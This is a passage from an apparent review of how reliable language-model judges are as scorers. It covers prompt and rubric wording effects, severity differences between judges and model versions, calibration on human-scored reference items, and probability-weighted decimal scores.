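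To measure the effect, the researchers grouped texts that got the same score and calculated how much estimated quality varied within each group. They averaged this variation over the scores for each of the four versions of the prompt. Their statistic C_V is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean. It is 0 if the average variation is the same in every version, and they accept values up to 0.1.

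No judge met that limit on every criterion. For news summaries, GPT-4o had a C_V of 0.05 or 0.06 for relevance, consistency and fluency, but 0.29 for coherence. The smaller GPT-4o-mini had 0.60 for fluency but 0.06 for coherence, so a larger model's scores don't always vary less. For images, every value exceeded 0.1, and the highest was 1.32.

The judges ranked images in a stable order, with high reliability (0.80 to 0.96), even though the range of quality each score covered changed with the prompt. But their image scores had almost no correlation with people's. For text, the correlations with human scores were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5.

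A low C_V doesn't guarantee that two wordings give the same scores. If a rewording moved all the cut points up by the same amount, the judge would give lower scores, but most bands would be as wide as before, so C_V would hardly change.

The researchers also tried defining the criteria for chat replies in more detail. GPT-4o's C_V for naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for reasoning. For GPT-4o-mini, adding the request for reasoning to the detailed prompt raised C_V from 0.21 to 0.47. The detailed definitions barely improved reliability, but replacing the three-point scale with a five-point one raised it from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

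### The order and labels of the levels

A rubric's layout can change the scores even when the descriptions stay the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five judges on five-level rubrics. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 20–24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and 32–46% of the scores from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing the numbers with the letters E to A changed 18–20% of GPT-4o's scores.

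The researchers didn't subtract the differences between identical runs, so these changes include some that would have happened anyway. In the reversal experiment by Kim and colleagues, between 2% and 36% of judges' scores changed at temperature 0 when the prompt stayed the same.

On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was nearly the same with the usual order (0.57), the reversed order (0.58) and letters (0.56). A quarter of the scores can change with so little effect on the correlation because most changes are small and neither layout is better on average.

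Reversing the order still matters for a single score. It changed GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench by an average of 0.29 points, up or down. Because the scores are whole numbers, the squared changes also average at least 0.29, so the root-mean-square difference between the two layouts is at least √0.29 = 0.54 points. If both layouts contribute equally, the error in each score is at least 0.54 / √2 = 0.38 points, including run-to-run variation. Two scores from different layouts must therefore differ by more than one point on the five-point scale to exceed this noise.

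*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It treats rubric scoring as a multiple-choice question and finds that six judges favoured certain positions in the list of levels, though the preferred position varied by judge. The order of the criteria in a prompt had a separate effect. The paper proposes scoring each text several times with the levels rearranged, so that every score appears equally often in every position.

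Averaging over layouts may also bring scores closer to human ratings. When Kim and colleagues averaged each normal score with its converted reversed score, agreement with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 comparisons, by up to 0.04 in Kendall's tau. But the average of two whole numbers can end in a half, which breaks ties, so some of the gain may come from averaging itself rather than from cancelling the effect of the numbering.

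### Bare scales, described ends and full rubrics

A prompt that specifies only a scale from 1 to 10 leaves the difference between a 6 and a 7 up to the judge. Describing a 1 and a 10 defines the ends of the scale, and describing every level is an attempt to define the boundaries between adjacent scores as well.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much written scoring guidance helps. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored each BiGGen Bench response five times on a scale from 1 to 5. The full prompt included criteria with a description of each score level, plus a sample answer worth a 5. In the table, repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when repeated scores are identical and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Agreement with people is a correlation.

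| Prompt includes | GPT-4o: repeatability | GPT-4o: agreement with people | Llama: repeatability | Llama: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and sample answer | 0.908 | 0.666 | 0.806 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.921 | 0.638 | 0.824 | 0.581 |
| Sample answer only | 0.909 | 0.591 | 0.807 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.758 | 0.346 |

Without the criteria or the sample answer, GPT-4o was almost as consistent as before, but it agreed much less with people. A researcher who looked only at repeatability would conclude that the rubric was unnecessary. When GPT-4o gave a score without reasoning first, removing the criteria had a larger effect on repeatability, lowering alpha from 0.912 to 0.818.

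Describing only levels 1 and 5 worked as well as describing all five, and gave slightly higher agreement with people. The judges apparently inferred the middle levels from the two ends, or made little use of the middle descriptions. This fits the finding in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* that telling a judge what earns the top score makes many of its scores more consistent across scales. Both of Yamauchi's judges are old now, and newer models might use the middle descriptions better.

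In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten newer models on about 500 sentences each for sentiment and toxicity. The shortest prompt had only an instruction and a scale, a medium one added three examples, and the longest described every value and added scoring principles, more examples and a step-by-step procedure. For sentiment, agreement with human ratings was 0.96 with all three prompts. For toxicity, where the human raters also disagreed more with each other, agreement rose from 0.91 with the shortest prompt to 0.94 with the longest, and the average bias fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The longest prompt changed several things at once, so the level descriptions may not be the only cause of the improvement.

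A more detailed prompt can also change which kind of error a judge tends to make. In a second task, the same models judged whether answers to difficult questions were correct, with an average accuracy of 96.5%. With the detailed prompt, the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points, although overall accuracy barely changed.

Scored examples have an especially strong effect. Li and colleagues began their study after finding that adding one example of a 4-point answer to a prompt for judging a financial assistant shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In their experiments, a sample answer labelled 1, 2, 3 or 4 pulled several judges' scores towards that number. A sample labelled 5 changed 35–49% of the scores but gave some of the highest agreement with people, so a large change in scores can be an improvement.

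### A written rubric doesn't guarantee the human level

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave language model judges written criteria with ordered levels for essays by English learners. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human label 14% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30%. Human raters matched one another 51% of the time, but people who grade together often share habits that their rubric doesn't mention.

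The method of combining human ratings explains only part of this. Almost 47% of the human averages fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, which raised the labels by about a quarter of a level on average. But a judge that missed all of those labels and no others would still have been right 53% of the time.

The judges' severity probably contributed, since all three rated texts lower on average than people did on six of the seven datasets with ordered levels. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions could produce this pattern, and cite earlier work in which language models penalised essays for small errors that human graders overlooked. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, judges given the essay rubric agreed with each other at 0.38 but with the human labels at only 0.18. The rubric was clear enough for the judges to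 agree somewhat, but it didn't convey how the human raters had applied it.

Longer reasoning and the companies' more expensive models didn't change this overall pattern. But Perplexity's Decider, a model fine-tuned to choose among fixed answers, matched the human level 47–51% of the time with the same criteria. Human-level agreement was therefore possible on these essays, though the Decider may have learned some of the raters' conventions in training.

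### Rewording a safety policy

Verdicts without a numeric scale also depend on wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), judges read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning by rearranging sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators checked each new version for changes in six aspects of meaning, including scope, exceptions and burden of proof.

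The next table shows verdict changes after rewording minus those between identical runs, so a negative value means that rewording changed fewer verdicts than a rerun. In the last column, the policy itself became more lenient.

| Judge | Verdicts that change on a rerun | Extra changes after any of the three rewordings | Extra changes when exceptions move | Changes from a strict to a lenient policy |
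|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Rerunning the same prompt isn't enough to measure how much a judge's verdicts depend on how the prompt is written. Fewer than 1% of Haiku's verdicts changed on a rerun, but moving the exceptions in the prompt changed another 6.4%. Rewording had no measurable effect beyond ordinary variation on GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge in the test.

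The judges tested by Weng and colleagues responded more strongly to changes in the policy's meaning than to changes in its wording. The lenient policy changed 32–71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", while the worst rewording that kept the meaning, which rearranged sentences, changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. But an error of several percent still matters when two agents' safety rates differ by only a few points.

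The errors are also hard to predict. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed 2.5–10.5% of the four smaller judges' verdicts. With a second base policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected of these four to the most affected, so a judge's stability on one policy may not carry over to another.

### Checklists and the choice of weights

One response to vague score levels is to replace the overall score with a list of narrow questions. The judge decides whether an essay states a position, gives evidence and answers an objection, rather than whether it is a 4 or a 5. A person can then check each answer against the text and see how the answers add up to the total.

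Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) developed a method of this kind, called RULERS, in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. A language model first turns the rubric into a list of checks that stays the same for every text. The judge marks each check 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. Software divides the points earned for each trait, such as organisation, by the maximum possible and converts the result to the trait's scale. Finally, RULERS uses 200 human-scored texts to learn how to combine the trait scores and to match the distribution of human scores.

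The table compares the methods with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The numbers are quadratic weighted kappas, which measure agreement with human scores beyond chance and penalise large disagreements more than small ones. "Calibrated" means the same 200 human scores were available for adjusting the results.

| Method | School essays | Summaries | Learner essays | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
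| One overall score | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.492 |
| Checklist | 0.463 | 0.274 | 0.105 | 0.562 |
| One overall score, calibrated | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |
| Checklist, calibrated | 0.546 | 0.389 | 0.328 | 0.582 |
| RULERS (calibrated) | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |

An ordinary checklist did no better overall than a single score, with or without calibration. RULERS did much better on both kinds of essay, but its advantage over a calibrated checklist was small on the other two tasks. Its agreement with people stayed fairly stable when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the rubric.

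Critics of checklists can reply that adding up checks only moves the difficult choices to the weights and cutoffs. A summary that passes four of five equally weighted checks but gets the article's central fact wrong scores 80%. If accuracy counts three times as much as each of the other checks, the same summary scores 4/7, or 57%. Someone also has to decide how many errors a text may contain before it fails the accuracy check, and which total deserves a 4. A judge that gives one overall score makes all these choices implicitly. A checklist lets people inspect them, but it doesn't determine which are correct. RULERS learns its weights from human scores, which is reasonable when such scores exist and the new texts resemble the old ones.

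The checks are also uncertain. On two datasets with yes/no criteria, the three language model judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested agreed with the human verdict 70–80% of the time. If a judge gets each of ten checks wrong 20% of the time, independently, the random error in the total has a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 1.3 checks. The standard deviation would be larger if errors tended to occur together, for instance because the judge misread the text.

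Fixing the list of checks keeps them the same for every text, but it also repeats any error in their wording. RULERS has a language model write the checks, and another attempt could produce a different list. Rerunning the judge with the same list wouldn't show how much the scores depend on that list. A researcher would have to generate several lists from the same rubric and score the same texts with each.

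## Different judges, new model versions and human raters

One judge may score every essay 150 points lower than another. Rerunning either judge would not show this difference, which appears only when both score the same essays. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, the source of the variances in the earlier calculation of distinguishable levels, every judge scored every essay.

### Twelve judges on the same essays

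Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, then made about 110,000 calls to 12 models from four providers, which cost roughly $460. Of the 2,377 essays, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national secondary-school exam and 1,400 were student essays in English. The table shows six judges' severity on the Portuguese essays, measured as the average difference from the human score on the scale from 0 to 1000.

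| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe judges are 219 points apart, but the correlations of all 12 judges lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone who chose a judge by its correlation would consider Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 almost interchangeable.

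Correlation doesn't measure severity because its formula subtracts each rater's average. Suppose people give three essays 400, 600 and 800. A lenient judge gives them 430, 630 and 830, and a severe one gives them 211, 411 and 611. Subtracting the averages turns all three sets of scores into −200, 0 and 200, so both judges have a correlation of 1 with the human scores. But if the pass mark is 600, the lenient judge passes two essays, as people do, and the severe judge passes only one.

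The Portuguese human scores come from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters, so the zero point for severity is uncertain. That doesn't affect the 219-point gap, which is a difference between judges.

Two trained raters independently scored each of the English essays. Their average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the 11 judges (one of the 12 had become unavailable by then) spanned 15–33% of it, depending on the set of essays. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since the range among 11 judges will usually be wider than the gap between two people. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of the trained raters. All 11 judges were stricter than the trained raters on all four sets.

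A judge's severity also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the order of the judges from lenient to severe stayed nearly the same for Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed more for English (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones moved some judges' scores by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 changed each judge's average by at most 9 points.

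Severity can also differ between weak and strong texts. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points higher than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this is a statistical artefact. Some essays are in the top fifth because a person scored them too generously, and any second rater would tend to score those lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. The pattern persisted in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last.

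### Calibrating a judge on human-scored texts

Every judge reached a reliability of 0.80 with one or two runs per essay when only variation between repeated runs counted as error. More runs would bring a judge's scores closer to its own average, not to the human average. On three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge differed more from a trained rater than a second trained rater did. In one set, scored from 1 to 6, the best judge typically differed from the first rater by 0.85 points, and the second rater by 0.63.

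A more effective remedy is to have the judge score some texts with known human scores, called reference items, and subtract its average error on them from all later scores. Sunkavalli tested this on 400 other Portuguese essays at a time. Without this correction, the judges' typical error was 191 points. It fell to 167 points with 10 reference items, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

A short calculation explains why the improvement stops. Suppose that after removing a judge's severity, its scores still differ from the human ones by a typical 159 points, in directions that vary from essay to essay. An estimate of severity from n reference items then has a standard error of 159/√n, and the total error is:

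total error = 159 × √(1 + 1/n)

This gives 167, 162 and 160 points for 10, 30 and 100 items, the same values Sunkavalli observed. A thousand items would still give 159. The remainder comes from the judge's individual opinions, its random error and errors in the human scores.

Stretching or compressing the judge's scale as well as shifting it reduced the error to 154 points, but this improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A more flexible method, which matched the judge's whole distribution of scores to the human one, had an error of 178 points because it fitted random noise in the 100 reference items.

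Calibration matters most when scores are used to make decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by Nova Lite's. After calibration on 100 essays, these wrong fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%. The calibrated judge still gave the wrong result for about a quarter of the essays.

### When a different judge changes the ranking

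Sunkavalli also expected severity to distort the choice of a judge. To test this, Sunkavalli ranked the 12 judges by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with people that drops when a judge is too strict, then subtracted each judge's severity and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was only 0.029. Chance alone could produce swaps of up to 0.107, so these swaps are not evidence that severity distorted the ranking.

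This null result supports treating the choice of a judge and its calibration as separate problems. It also fits the simpler case of one judge scoring many texts, where a constant severity cancels out. But the test was weak, because it could only detect a correction that changed a comparison by more than half the range of the 12 judges' kappas, which lie between 0.18 and 0.38.

The test also didn't cover leaderboards on which different judges score different models. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model with a lenient judge can then outrank a better model with a strict one. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, five judges differed in leniency by about a third of the range of model ability. Rescoring a model with another judge shifted its estimated ability by up to 0.36 units. Estimating each judge's leniency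 from shared answers and subtracting it reduced the shift to at most 0.06.

Correcting for severity doesn't make judges agree when they have different preferences. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare pairs of answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which users had already voted for one answer. Constant severity can't affect a pairwise verdict, since it would lower both answers equally. Yet Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking of the nine models and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both small models, came closest to the human ranking. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna, run with its reasoning switched off, had the lowest value, 0.17.

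The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, but Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth. This may reflect a preference for models from the same company, although Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, rated Anthropic's models lower than the voters did. The votes measure what users liked, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong about quality. Adding a second judge doesn't resolve the disagreement, because both judges can differ from the voters in the same way. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs of models with a clear human winner, and both disagreed on the same pair.

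Other rankings change less with a different judge. In *Pander Score* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy, changing the judge reordered only models that were statistically tied. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, GPT-5.6-sol gave most of the 11 models lower scores than GPT-5.4-mini did. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.91 on one measure but 0.66 on another. A ranking from one judge on one measure may therefore not hold for another judge or measure.

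### New versions of the same model

A new version of a model is in effect a new judge, even if its name hardly changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

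All five changes were larger than chance could explain. If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' essay scores would fall by 133 points even if the writing had not changed. Agreement with human raters also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change and agreement would not.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) found larger shifts with current models. The models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, on its official scale from 1 to 4, where a 3 or 4 favours acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, while Opus 5.5 favoured accepting only 10% of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash favoured accepting 68% of 60 papers, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 15%. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on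 only 1 to 5 of about two dozen papers.

Stating the acceptance rate in the prompt didn't help. When Guo told both versions of Opus that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the older one favoured 92% of the papers and the newer one 12%. The gap is partly due to the newer version writing more critical reviews. Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and gave the text to GPT-6.1 Sol, which favoured accepting more than a third of the papers when it read the older version's reviews and 1% when it read the newer version's.

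The order of the papers changed much less than the verdicts. Guo also asked each version to estimate what percentage of submissions a paper was better than. On 57 papers, the two versions' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for reruns of a single version. If each version had picked its top 17 of 56 papers, they would have agreed on about 12, compared with about 5 by chance, and nearly a third of each version's picks would have been different.

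Newer versions aren't always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight models on machine learning research proposals. The last column subtracts the turnover from rerunning the same version.

| Change of version | Average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changes | Turnover beyond reruns, in percentage points |
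|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 lower (could be chance) | 39% | 35 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 14 |

Gemma's average score barely changed with the new version, but its ranking of the proposals changed the most. The new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. The new ranking may well be better, because the new version separated sound reference proposals from flawed ones much more clearly.

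The new Mistral version failed in another way, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and listed more defects for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Evidently it could distinguish the two, but its scores no longer reflected the difference. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores.

These cases need different remedies. Calibration on reference items works if the new version only scores higher or lower overall. If the new version ranks proposals differently, no formula can convert old scores into new ones, because two proposals with the same old score may now get different ones. Someone then has to rescore all the proposals. If the new version gives nearly everything the same score, calibration won't work because the scores no longer contain the information it needs. Zhang and Yang propose checking for all three problems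 with about 200 calls on reference proposals before using a new version.

Judging from Sunkavalli's data, a routine check that rescores the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts in the table at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. Such checks can also catch changes unrelated to the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates one by telling the same judge to choose the lower score whenever it hesitates between two.

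A newer or larger judge is not necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases of judges and found a reliable gain in only two, both from a very small Qwen model to the next size up.

### Consistent judges that are often wrong

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgments. One benchmark, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of answers, with one objectively correct answer in each pair. The table shows results for five of the judges on JudgeBench. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha across identical runs at temperature 0, and kappa measures agreement with the correct verdict beyond chance.

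| Judge | Repeatability | Verdicts that change when the answers swap places | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.878 | 18.8% | 0.545 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on this benchmark but one of the least accurate. It reproduced its verdicts almost perfectly when the answers stayed in the same order, but more than a third of its verdicts changed when the order changed. MiniMax M2.7 varied more between runs but was right far more often. Opus 4.6 was both repeatable and accurate.

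A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-bench, which compares judges with human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench. MT-bench ranks are especially fragile because all 21 kappas lie between 0.38 and 0.51, with an average gap of 0.007 between neighbours. By a rough calculation, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.014, so the third decimal and many of the ranks mean little.

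Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement with people on MT-bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.5. They attribute the gap to agreement by chance, which can explain only part of it. If a third of verdicts would match by chance, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and the kappas appear to include. The study covers only five weeks in spring 2026, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or restricted, so current judges in normal use may do better.

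### People disagree and drift too

Trained people can agree closely on a familiar task, as the two English essay raters did, but peer reviewers agree much less. Across 36,464 ICLR submissions, Guo found that one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. On 99 of the papers, Opus 5.5's estimates correlated with the average of two reviewers at 0.44, compared with 0.23 for a third reviewer. The difference is just within the range of chance, but there is no sign that the model's ordering of papers matches reviewers' less closely than another reviewer's would.

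The result of such a comparison depends heavily on which people and judges take part. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) estimated the quality of 1,600 news summaries once from the scores of eight people and once from those of 17 small open-weight models, correcting for each rater's severity. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers removed the crowd workers and the smallest models, leaving three expert raters and the seven largest models.

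Models aren't stricter than people on every task. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model was the most lenient rater, followed by the human raters and then an older kind of scoring software. On the task that needed more interpretation, the human raters' severity varied most from one classroom scenario to the next. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found that nine models ranked social media comments by hatefulness in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the models apparently had a higher threshold for saying that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence.

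*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a programme in which people regularly review AI agents. Reviewers differed in severity mainly on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether something had happened, such as a video freezing. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer from batch to batch. Otherwise, a drop in scores caused by a stricter new reviewer looks the same as one caused by a worse agent. Overlap can't reveal a change in standards that all the reviewers share, and the same is true of a group of model judges. A fixed set of reference items helps in both cases, provided their original human scores are sound.

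### A score from an unnamed judge

Suppose an unnamed judge gives a student's essay 640 out of 1000. If the judge was Llama 3.3 70B, adjusting for its average severity gives a human-equivalent score of 610. If it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the equivalent is 829. Knowing only the model family helps little, since the equivalent for Sonnet 4.5 is 696. None of these figures accounts for random error or the judge's idiosyncrasies, which calibration can't remove.

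Readers can still compare the 640 with scores that the same judge gave other essays using the same prompt. An essay that got 400 in that batch is probably worse, even if nobody knows how strict the judge was. But readers can't conclude that an essay that got 700 in another batch is probably better unless both batches used the same model version and prompt, or both judges also scored a common set of essays.

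Pass marks and verdicts lose the most meaning when the model version isn't reported. Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 62% of randomly chosen ICLR papers, while Opus 5.5 recommended accepting 10%. Guo advises conferences to report the exact model version, the software used to run it and its reasoning setting, and to recheck any threshold against human decisions for each version. Even a named version may become unavailable for later checks. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays, so nobody on that account could have it score a new set of reference items.

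## Ways to obtain finer scores, and whether the extra digits carry information

Researchers have several methods for replacing tied whole numbers with decimals. As with a longer scale, the extra digits carry information only if they order tied texts correctly more often than a coin toss would. A fair comparison therefore gives each tie half a point, because counting ties as failures would make even random decimals look like an improvement.

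### The case for decimals

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which whole-number scores hide a difference that the judge detected. Two AI agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The other checked its work against an altered copy of the database, and its query later failed a hidden test. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read both attempts together and wrote an analysis before scoring them. Its analysis reliably identified the flaw but described it in mild terms, such as calling the better attempt "slightly cleaner".

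On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge's most probable score was the same for both attempts in 88 of 100 runs and higher for the better attempt in the other 12. Kwok and colleagues then replaced the most probable score with the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. The better attempt scored higher in 69 runs and lower in 31. With 20 levels, which the prompt labelled with letters so that software could read their probabilities, it scored higher in 77 runs and lower in 23. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have put the better attempt ahead in about 56 runs (the original 12 plus half of the 88), so the decimals carried information about this pair.

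Kwok and colleagues concede that a finer scale gives the judge no new information about the text. They think it only keeps slightly different assessments from being rounded to the same number.

One illustrative pair can't show how often this happens. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% when the researchers used 20 score tokens instead of one, but they counted a pair as correct only if the better attempt scored strictly higher. They also report the average gap between correct and incorrect attempts divided by the gap's standard deviation, which rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 78.1% to 78.8%. Most of the reported 4.4-point gain therefore probably comes from counting ties as failures.

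### Weighted averages compared with the most probable score

Wang and colleagues tested the weighted average from *G-EVAL* more widely. They used four judges and three ways of asking for a judgment, with and without a brief written explanation before the score, and gave ties half a point. The weighted average was more accurate than the most probable answer in 92 of 120 comparisons.

The next table shows pointwise results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one response is known to be better. The scale ran from 1 to 9.

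| Judge | Score only: most probable / weighted | Gain | Explanation first: most probable / weighted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 / 88.0% | 4.0 | 85.1 / 87.4% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 / 79.3% | 7.1 | 69.6 / 72.7% | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 / 72.1% | 9.4 | 60.4 / 63.8% | 3.4 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 / 75.2% | 9.2 | 64.3 / 64.6% | 0.3 |

Nearly all the gain from weighted averages comes from ties. When GPT-4o gave no explanation, its most probable scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the weighted averages put 72% of those in the right order. That is 22 percentage points better than a coin toss on the tied pairs, which adds 3.7 points to overall accuracy, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the weighted averages were right on 69% of the tied pairs. On pairs that weren't tied, the two kinds of score were about equally accurate. The extra digits therefore carry some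 information, but they still give the wrong order for more than a quarter of the tied pairs.

When Wang and colleagues rounded the weighted averages to whole numbers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.2% on the 1–9 scale, but only from 86.7% to 86.5% on a 1–99 scale. Rounding on the 99-point scale tied just 3% of the pairs, and the unrounded averages had ordered 53% of those correctly, which is hardly better than chance. For Llama, it tied 7% of the pairs, and the unrounded averages had ordered 61% of those correctly, so the lost digits carried a little information. One point on the 99-point scale equals about 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so the first decimal of GPT-4o's weighted averages helped to order the texts and the second added almost nothing.

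Asking the judge to score on a longer scale didn't add the useful detail found in its probabilities. When GPT-4o's scale changed from 1–9 to 1–99, ties between its most probable scores rose from 17% to 20% of the pairs, and the accuracy of those scores fell from 84.0% to 81.7%.

### "Yes" probabilities and internal probes

Girrbach and colleagues compared weighted averages with two alternatives, the probability that the model answers "yes" to a question about quality and the output of a linear probe. The probe multiplies each of the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the text, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers choose the weights by training the probe on examples of better and worse responses.

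The table shows the average accuracy over ten sets of pairs. Ties between whole-number scores were broken at random, so the first column already includes the accuracy gained by guessing.

| Judge | Whole numbers, 1–10 | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
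| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

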